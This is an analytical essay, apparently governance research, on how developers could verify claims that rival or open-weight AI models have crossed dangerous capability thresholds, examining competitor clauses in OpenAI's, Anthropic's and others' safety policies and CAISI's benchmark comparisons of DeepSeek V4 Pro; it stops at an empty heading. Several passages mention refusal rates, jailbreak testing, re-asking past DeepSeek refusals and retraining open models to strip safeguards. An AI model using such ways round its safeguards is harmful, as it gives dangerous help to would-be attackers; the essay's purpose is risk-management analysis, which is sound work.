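# Verifying claims that rival or open-weight AI models already exceed a capability threshold

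## What is being claimed when a rival model is said to have crossed a threshold?

Several companies that build advanced AI models have published safety policies that require them to guard a model more closely once it can do some specified dangerous thing. Some of these policies also contain a *competitor clause*, which lets a rival's model affect the safeguards a developer requires of itself. The reasoning is that guarding one's own model achieves little if a would-be poisoner can already get the same help from someone else's. Whether this applies in a given case depends on what the rival's model can do and for whom. That can be hard to establish, since the developer invoking the clause may never have had proper access to the rival's model.

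### Thresholds, safeguards and tests

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance as the point at which it must apply stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a capable model and keep the model from causing harm by itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches it when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means that the help counts only to the extent that it goes beyond what the same person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI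 requires tighter security around it, and protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, even when users try *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a refusal). It can also monitor use and stop people who are seeking something harmful, or give access only to people it has reason to trust.

In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and protections.) A year later, OpenAI did the same for all three models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the framework. But the levels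 were still in use in November, when OpenAI determined that two newer models met the High biological and chemical threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Saying that a developer treats a model as High is a weaker claim than saying that the developer found it to be High. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. If a developer applies the High label as a precaution for this reason, a competitor cannot later cite the label as proof that the model crossed the threshold.

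Developers also set their thresholds at different points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat, so a model could cross it without crossing Anthropic's. When a developer says that a rival "has crossed the threshold", the relevant threshold is the one in the developer's own policy, regardless of what the rival may have announced under its own.

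Testers cannot responsibly check whether a model has reached such a level by having a novice try to make a pathogen with it, so they rely on substitutes. The cheapest is a *benchmark*, a standard set of scored questions or tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models independently, uses one on practical virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. Benchmarks can mislead if their questions or answers were in a model's training data (*contamination*). The usual remedy is a *held-out benchmark*, whose questions developers have never had and so cannot have trained on. An *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, is closer to the threshold's own wording. OpenAI uses automated tests as indicators, can order slower and more expensive studies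 to check them, and decides by an overall judgment of the evidence.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, a larger computing budget or further training. Much of this work goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI says it tests with the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better method.

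Finally, models reach the public in two ways. A model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters or *weights*, which are set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and modify it. Outsiders can use a *closed-weight model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Whoever runs the service can monitor and vet its users, but nobody is in a position to do this for users of a downloaded copy.

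### Five claims in one

The usual name for the reasoning behind competitor clauses is *marginal risk*, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already out there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts the case for open models in these terms: if a release merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds very little risk. This is plausible, but "cheap" and "accessible" are doing a good deal of work. A *parity claim*, the bare statement that one model is about as capable as another, includes neither. When a developer says "others already have this" as a reason to relax its own safeguards, it needs all of the following to be true:

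1. **Capability.** The rival model has the specific ability that the threshold describes.
2. **Access.** The people of concern can get the model.
3. **Safeguards.** The rival's safeguards are absent, or those people can remove them.
4. **Comparison.** For the harm in question, the rival model is at least as capable as the developer's own.
5. **Duration.** The situation will last.

A rival model can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a company called Alder has trained a model that can walk a novice through making a known pathogen. Alder learns from a reliable source that a competitor, Birch, has a model that does this equally well. Birch's model runs only on Birch's own computers, where sixty researchers use it. Alder is right about capability and comparison, but its claim fails on access, because if it now releases its model without safeguards,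 novices will have something they could not get the day before. Now suppose that anyone can download a small open-weight model, Cedar, which refuses nothing but whose instructions leave the novice stuck at an early step. Cedar meets the conditions on access and safeguards but fails on capability. Alder cannot combine Birch's capability with Cedar's availability, because the same rival model has to meet all five conditions. A phrase like "others already have this" makes it easy to switch from one rival to another partway through the argument.

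Real cases divide along the same lines. When the capability being claimed is unclear, it is usually because a description such as "good at cyberattacks" or "good at biology" is too coarse. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a 2026 comparison of open and closed models on hacking tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of 70 separate tasks, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Whether DeepSeek's model had caught up with Opus 4.5 therefore depends on which danger one has in mind. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers both automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and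 automating the discovery and use of software flaws. The network attack bears on the first and many of the 70 tasks bear on the second, so a claim of parity could be true for one part of the threshold and false for the other.

Access can lag behind capability by weeks or more. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and opened it to the public on July 9. During the preview, a competitor could truthfully have said that the model existed, but not that novices had it. Price also affects access. The Decoder reports that one long run of the network simulation cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nearly anyone who can operate the software could afford to run an open-weight model at that price.

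A model's test scores and the strength of its safeguards cannot be inferred from each other, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show. The group tested several versions of the same underlying model with different protections. One task asked for help in evading the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. A version with all biological safeguards removed refused none of the requests, and an early version without the outer layer of automatic filters refused 2.1%. Every version with the full protections meant for the public refused all of them. SecureBio therefore warns that its headline scores exclude refused questions and do not describe the help that ordinary users can get.

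Safeguards also come in degrees. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refuses 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It is unclear whether a 66% refusal rate counts as an absence of safeguards.

If a model answers one time in three, some users might say it has crossed the threshold, but a user who needs twenty answers in a row might not. The question is simpler for open-weight models. The institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but that asking again got past the refusal. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have also retrained many open-weight models to carry out harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

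The condition on comparison is needed because a threshold is only a minimum, and two models that exceed it can pose very different risks. Suppose the rival's model gives a determined novice a one in twenty chance of success and the developer's new model gives one in two. Both might count as High, but releasing the new one without protection would still make things much worse. The comparison should therefore test both models on the same harm, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an example. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. This is decent evidence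 on comparison, though it comes from one kind of test and from a company that was about to publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

A claim about a closed model can soon go out of date, because the developer can change the model's protections at any time. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026 and received updated configurations on November 6. The updated version without the outer filters refused every request on the DNA-screening task, where its predecessor had refused almost none. Anyone who had relaxed their own rules because of the earlier result would have been relying on a figure that held for about a week. Nobody can recall open weights, but a comparison with an open-weight model still goes out of date when the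 developer making it trains a stronger model of its own. Forecasting that a rival will soon catch up is also different from claiming that it already has. The *capability lag*, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and another model matching it, may be only a few months, but during those months the rival does not have the ability.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five conditions, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure of the whole claim. In practice they are not independent. Publishing a model's weights largely settles access, safeguards and duration together, so disputes about open-weight models are mostly about capability and comparison. With a rival's closed model, all five conditions are still open to dispute, and evidence about one may not help to establish another.

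### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can accept a false claim of this kind. Alder does so if it drops its protections because of a model Birch has in its laboratory. Novices who had no source of help can then get it from Alder, and Alder's reason for allowing this was false. A developer can also reject a true claim. It then keeps paying for safeguards and turning away some legitimate users, while the people it worries about download equivalent help elsewhere.

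Rejecting a true claim can have significant drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which watches its most capable models for signs of dangerous activity, adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. That figure gives some idea of the scale, though the monitoring is not a biological safeguard. Anthropic worries more broadly that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

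Keeping safeguards in such a case still adds a little safety, because a second unguarded source may be easier to use than the first, or reach people who had not heard of it. How much difference this makes is unclear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models, relative to closed ones, among the unresolved questions. A company that has wrongly kept its safeguards can also drop them once better evidence comes in, but it cannot recall weights it has wrongly published.

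The party making the claim is usually the one that would save money if it were accepted. It knows its own model far better than the rival's, and it may choose the tests and decide how much effort to spend on each model. Anthropic has commitments that depend on competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the relevant scenario applies. Its policy also bars organizations with a financial interest in the company from acting as external reviewers of its risk reports, and the reason for that rule applies equally to a developer's verdict on its rivals.

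A company wants its advertising to show that its model is better than everyone else's, but under a competitor clause it gains if the model looks no better than a rival's at enabling a particular harm. The rival may be happy to have its model called powerful, because that impresses customers. The two companies can then agree, for commercial reasons, that the rival's model is very capable before anybody has tested whether it can help a novice make a pathogen.

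## Which rules let a rival's model change a developer's obligations, and what proof do they ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both specified when a competitor's conduct can change what they require of themselves, and Google DeepMind and Meta have looser provisions to similar effect. These policies are voluntary, and each company writes, interprets and can change its own. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a different kind of comparison with another model and sets conditions on how well the developer must know that model.

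| Provision | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | That it has made an adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
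| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Another developer has deployed a model that crossed a threshold | A review of such deployments and public evidence of their safeguards | The same | Nothing specific to the comparison |
| Anthropic, version 2 footnote | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | None stated | Anthropic | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |
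| Anthropic, version 3 | Comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision | An analysis of the competitive landscape | Anthropic, with approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Risk Report, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | A model is no riskier than a reference model already accepted as safe | Benchmark scores, plus detailed knowledge of the reference model | The developer, reporting to the EU's AI Office | A justification to the AI Office |

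### What OpenAI has to confirm

OpenAI's main competitor clause is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025. It covers the case where another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. (Critical is the level above High. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.) If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

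- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's framework does not define "rigorously confirm". It doesn't specify which tests a rival's model must undergo, how much access the testers need or how confident they must be. For its own models, OpenAI sets indicative test scores in advance, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and can order deeper studies. The framework does not require at least this much evidence before OpenAI declares another developer's model High, and for a closed model OpenAI often couldn't get it.

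OpenAI's work on Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, suggests how much evidence a determination can require. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI said on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it believed Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Reaching a conclusion took OpenAI more than three weeks after its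 first decision, even with full access to the model and its own staff to run the tests. If "rigorously" means anything like this, press reports and a rival's published scores will not be enough.

The clause also doesn't fully cover the five things that a developer has to establish before relying on a rival's model: capability, access, safeguards, comparison and duration. It deals directly with capability and safeguards. But it doesn't require that anyone of concern can get the rival's model, since "develop or release" covers a model that never leaves the rival's laboratory. It also doesn't require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's, as long as it is High, so OpenAI could in principle invoke the clause for a model much stronger than a competitor's barely High one.

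The condition on overall risk should catch both problems, because an honest assessor would see that a model locked in a laboratory doesn't help novices and that releasing a much better model adds to the danger. But the clause then relies mostly on this condition, which OpenAI needs only to "assess". The clause requires rigorous confirmation that the rival's model exists and lacks protection, but not that OpenAI can safely relax its own requirements.

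OpenAI's summaries of the clause are narrower than the clause itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, applies the clause when another developer "releases" a high-risk system and requires OpenAI to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed". This is a better test because it would rule out a model that nobody outside the rival company can use. The framework's change log also refers only to a release, and to a system that OpenAI "would assess" as High or Critical, which makes clear that OpenAI's own threshold counts. If OpenAI invoked the clause over an unreleased model, the text of section 4.3 would support that decision, but OpenAI's summaries would contradict it.

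The clause has no expiry date and no specific duty to check again. OpenAI promises in general terms to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges. But if it relaxed a requirement because of a rival's closed model, and the rival then tightened its protections, Section 4.3 sets no deadline for OpenAI to notice the change or restore the old requirement. The promise to stay more protective than the rival presumably still applies, though keeping it would mean tracking the rival's safeguards indefinitely.

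### What the conditions leave open

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival restricts a developer very little when the rival has no protections. A developer competing with an open-weight model that refuses nothing could meet it with only a few refusals. The overall-risk condition is then the only real limit, but it applies to each adjustment separately and doesn't cap the total. If ten developers loosened their safeguards one after another, and each raised the overall risk by 3%, each might reasonably call that no meaningful increase. Together they would have raised the risk by about 34% without breaking a rule. These numbers are invented, and real developers may be more careful.

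OpenAI's duty to disclose is also narrow. It must announce an adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about the change. It must also share information to validate one claim, that its safeguards are still better than the rival's. It doesn't have to publish the evidence that the rival's model is High or Critical, or its assessment of overall risk. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed demonstration that a particular open-weight model can help make a pathogen would help people who want to make one. OpenAI could show such evidence to a government body or an independent tester in confidence, but section 4.3 doesn't require that either.

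The clause identifies the decision-maker only as "we". Under the framework's general rules, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group may seek independent expert opinion but does not have to, so the people who would benefit from a finding about a rival can make it without consulting anyone outside the company.

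Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, the company had said that it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune doesn't give the conditions, but the clause seems to cover Critical models. That was odd in 2025 because, as the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed, OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. Until OpenAI defines the safeguards a Critical model needs, it is hard to judge whether a rival's are "comparable".

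### A quieter route through "baseline risk"

Under a less-noticed provision in Section 4.2, rivals' models can also affect whether the Safety Advisory Group judges a model's safeguards good enough. Besides the model's capability, the associated dangers and the safeguards themselves, the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To assess that risk, it reviews outside models "which have crossed the capability thresholds", along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models".

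The phrase "public evidence" covers the other models' safeguards, not their capabilities. The text assumes that certain models have crossed the thresholds and gives no way to establish this. Unlike section 4.3, it is limited to models that companies have deployed, which is an improvement. But it doesn't require rigorous confirmation or an announcement that a comparison made a difference, and it includes no promise to stay more protective than the rival.

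Section 4.3 lets OpenAI change the standard, whereas section 4.2 helps it judge whether a given set of safeguards meets the standard. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. The standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a reviewer who believes that dangerous help is already available elsewhere will probably accept weaker safeguards as sufficient. Treating the same decision as an adjustment under section 4.3 would require rigorous confirmation and a public statement.

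One partial remedy is OpenAI's commitment to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context, subject to redactions. Readers should therefore be able to learn of a comparison with rivals if it was decisive, but they have no such assurance if it was one consideration among several.

Rivals' models have less effect on OpenAI's thresholds themselves. The High threshold for biology compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so a model stays High even if competitors catch up. The framework also tracks only risks that nobody could bring about with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". For novel weapons, Anthropic similarly uses a past baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's model can affect what a developer does about a dangerous capability, but not whether the developer has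 to report it.

Meta built a comparison with other models into the highest threshold of its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. The threshold depends on whether a model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model already enabled that scenario, Meta's might never reach the threshold, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception. This makes evidence about other models more important than under OpenAI's clause, and errors harder for outsiders to see.

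### From a footnote to the structure of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's clause began as a footnote in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to October 2024. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a capability threshold, or was on track to do so imminently, in a way that seriously endangered the world. This was on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

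Anthropic's footnote was looser than OpenAI's later clause in two ways. It gave no standard of proof, whereas OpenAI's clause names one without defining it. It could also apply before the rival had the capability, because the rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" the threshold, and forecasts about competitors are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's clause requires that the scenario "has occurred". However, Anthropic's footnote did require the rival's conduct to pose a serious risk, so a model kept safely in a laboratory would have been a weak justification.

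The main text of version 2 also had a rule for doubtful cases, though it covered only Anthropic's own models. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. This is sensible for a developer's own model because doubt leads to more protection. Applied to a rival's model, the rule would have the opposite effect, because the less a developer knew about the model, the easier it would be to conclude that it had passed the threshold and that the developer could reduce its own safeguards. Doubt about a rival's model therefore has to count against a finding that it has passed the threshold.

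Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026, and brought competitors into the policy's main text. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is true of the old policy's main text, but not of the footnote. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone.

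The difference is smaller for the threshold that concerns novices and known weapons than for higher thresholds. At that lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including automatic filters, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and security against theft of the weights. Unless Anthropic changes the plan, a competitor's unguarded model gives it no reason to drop these protections. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights to roughly the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, which might or might not achieve that level.

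Anthropic records decisions about particular models in Risk Reports, where it explains why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. The argument can include an analysis of the competitive landscape. If comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, the board must approve it, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

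These are advantages over OpenAI's arrangement, in which the board may reverse a decision but doesn't have to approve it. Yet they concern who approves the decision, and the trustees may know no more about a rival's model than the managers do. If Anthropic tells the trustees that a competitor has an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, they can ask how the company knows. The policy lets them reject a poor answer but doesn't specify what evidence would be sufficient.

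### When a high standard of proof means less protection

Appendix A of Anthropic's new policy contains further commitments about competitors. Some depend on "clear evidence" and others on "strong evidence", and most add duties rather than remove them. Anthropic says they are meant to keep it in line with its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

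The words "strong evidence" therefore have the opposite effect from the one they would have in OpenAI's clause. When a developer wants to relax its safeguards, a high standard of proof protects the public, because the safeguards stay in place if the evidence is doubtful. But the same standard protects a developer that has promised to do more if its rivals do, since doubtful evidence doesn't trigger the extra duty. The easiest way for that developer to avoid the duty is to not look hard for evidence. Anthropic has conceded that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario in the appendix applies.

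The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similarly general reservation about competitors. The company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, since some protections do little for society unless everyone uses them. This reservation concerns how rivals handle dangerous models rather than whether they have them, and it specifies no triggering event or standard of proof.

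The argument for all these provisions, which OpenAI and Anthropic both make, is that one careful company can't make the world safe if others are careless. This is a good reason to take rivals into account when the claims about them are true, but it doesn't settle who should establish whether they are. Anthropic itself writes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and which cases are adequate. Until that happens, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily.

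A defender of OpenAI's clause could reply that written conditions are better than none. A company with no competitor clause might still respond to pressure from a reckless rival by interpreting its ordinary standards leniently, and the public would never hear of it. This seems right, and it is the best argument for the duty to announce. It gives less support to the requirement to "rigorously confirm", since a company can announce a confirmation without showing how it was done.

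### The EU's comparison with a safe model

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also lets a developer rely on a comparison with another model, but only if that model is a "safe reference model". It must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment process and had its risks judged acceptable. The developer must also have enough insight into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this insight when the developer built the reference model itself, but it would be difficult to obtain for a competitor's closed model.

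A developer can then treat its new model as "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a specific risk if three conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. No known difference between the two models gives reason to expect more risk. A model that meets these conditions needs less assessment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI will not consider it necessary to update its report on a model that passes this test.

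A developer using a competitor clause argues that its model is no worse than a dangerous one already available, while a developer using the Code argues that its model is no worse than one already found acceptable. Mistakes do less harm under the Code, because a model that really resembles a safe one is safe, whereas one that resembles a dangerous model is dangerous even if it adds little to the total danger. Yet the Code sets out the required evidence in more detail, including benchmark scores, a check for new kinds of harm and good knowledge of the other model. The benchmark requirement wouldn't transfer directly to competitor clauses, since low scores are better evidence that a model lacks an ability than high scores are that it can cause harm in practice. The requirement to know the other model well would transfer easily, and it is what the competitor clauses most obviously lack.

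OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not deploy it without further protections, regardless of what a rival has done. Even if OpenAI could satisfy section 4.3 of its voluntary policy, it would still have to satisfy this framework for the models that the law covers. But OpenAI says market analyses and insights from other deployed models inform its risk assessments, so its view of rivals could still affect what risk it considers acceptable.

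### The record of use

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower a safeguard. For OpenAI, the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not used section 4.3, which requires it to announce an adjustment. It is weaker evidence about section 4.2, which a reviewer could rely on without anyone outside the company knowing.

The closest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, for which the company compared the model's biological abilities with those of other open models. But OpenAI had also retrained its model to bring out the most dangerous abilities and concluded that it still didn't reach the company's High capability threshold, so OpenAI had no High-level safeguards to relax.

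OpenAI had more reason to use the clause for Astra, because it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it expected those protections to get in the way of some legitimate work. But its case for release relied on its own safeguards, not on rivals' models. Among other things, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. This doesn't show that OpenAI would never use the clause, and there may have been no rival model at the Critical level to cite.

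OpenAI may drop the clause when it rewrites the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. At a briefing for reporters in August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was necessary to prepare for similar developments outside the company. OpenAI said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and release, but didn't mention section 4.3. It does not seem to have published the new version by early December, although in November it released *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers how it contains and monitors its models from training to release.

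The largest documented effect of competitors on a developer's obligations so far came when Anthropic rewrote its policy, without using a competitor clause. Anthropic stopped committing to certain protections on its own because, it said, careless rivals might otherwise set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It didn't have to confirm anything about any particular model, because it was changing the policy rather than applying an exception to it. A strict standard of proof in a competitor clause can't prevent such a change, because a company that fails to meet the standard can still amend the policy based only on a prediction about its rivals.

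## How far can a developer's own claim of parity be trusted?

The easiest evidence to get about a rival's model is what the rival has published about it. Most new models come with a table comparing their test scores with those of well-known competitors, and a company that wanted to use a competitor clause could take a claim of parity directly from that table. In a few cases, the developers' figures can be checked against published scores from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department that has run its own tests on several Chinese open-weight models.

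### Two accounts of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the report's main results table, the model looks roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. V4 Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects, and Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90.1%, Opus 4.6 91.3% and GPT-5.4 93.0%. V4 Pro's rating in programming contests was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

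On May 1, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by DeepSeek's figures, but performed more like GPT-5 on CAISI's own tests. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were then about two months old, and GPT-5 was about eight months old.

DeepSeek hadn't quite claimed parity. In the text of its report, it put V4 Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models and called the model slightly worse than leading closed models at agent tasks, which require using tools over many steps. In DeepSeek's internal tests on these tasks, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The parity claim is therefore CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. That reading is fair, but anyone who relied on the table of scores alone would have missed that DeepSeek rated the model lower.

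CAISI's scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
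| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 | no score |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 32 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Of the nine tests, only CTF-Archive-Diamond directly measures an ability that a safety threshold might cover.

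The ties are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, also scored at least 90% on each mathematics test and 87% on GPQA-Diamond. A test can't show which model is best when nearly all of them get nearly everything right, so a developer that wants its model to look level with the leaders can use such a test to do so without cheating. The last three tests left much more room for models to differ, since even GPT-5.5 failed more than a fifth of each.

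### What made CAISI's comparison fairer

CAISI took several steps that a developer writing its own results table usually doesn't. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the nine, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, were held out. CAISI also gave every model the same scaffold and token budgets (a token is a word or piece of a word).

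A tester can make a model look weak by running it badly, for instance with a faulty installation. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented hardware, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score the company had reported. The match is good evidence that CAISI's copy worked, but weaker evidence that it worked properly on agent tasks, where a model makes hundreds of tool calls and more can go wrong than in answering exam questions.

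The advance commitment would also be more convincing if outsiders could check it. When CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, its published results included none of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro later fell behind. By July 2026 it had added a new hacking test and no longer reported ARC-AGI-2. Testers have to replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so these changes aren't suspicious in themselves. But publishing a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation would take CAISI almost no effort and would let outsiders confirm that it had chosen them in advance.

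The earlier results show that the pattern didn't depend on the new tests. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2

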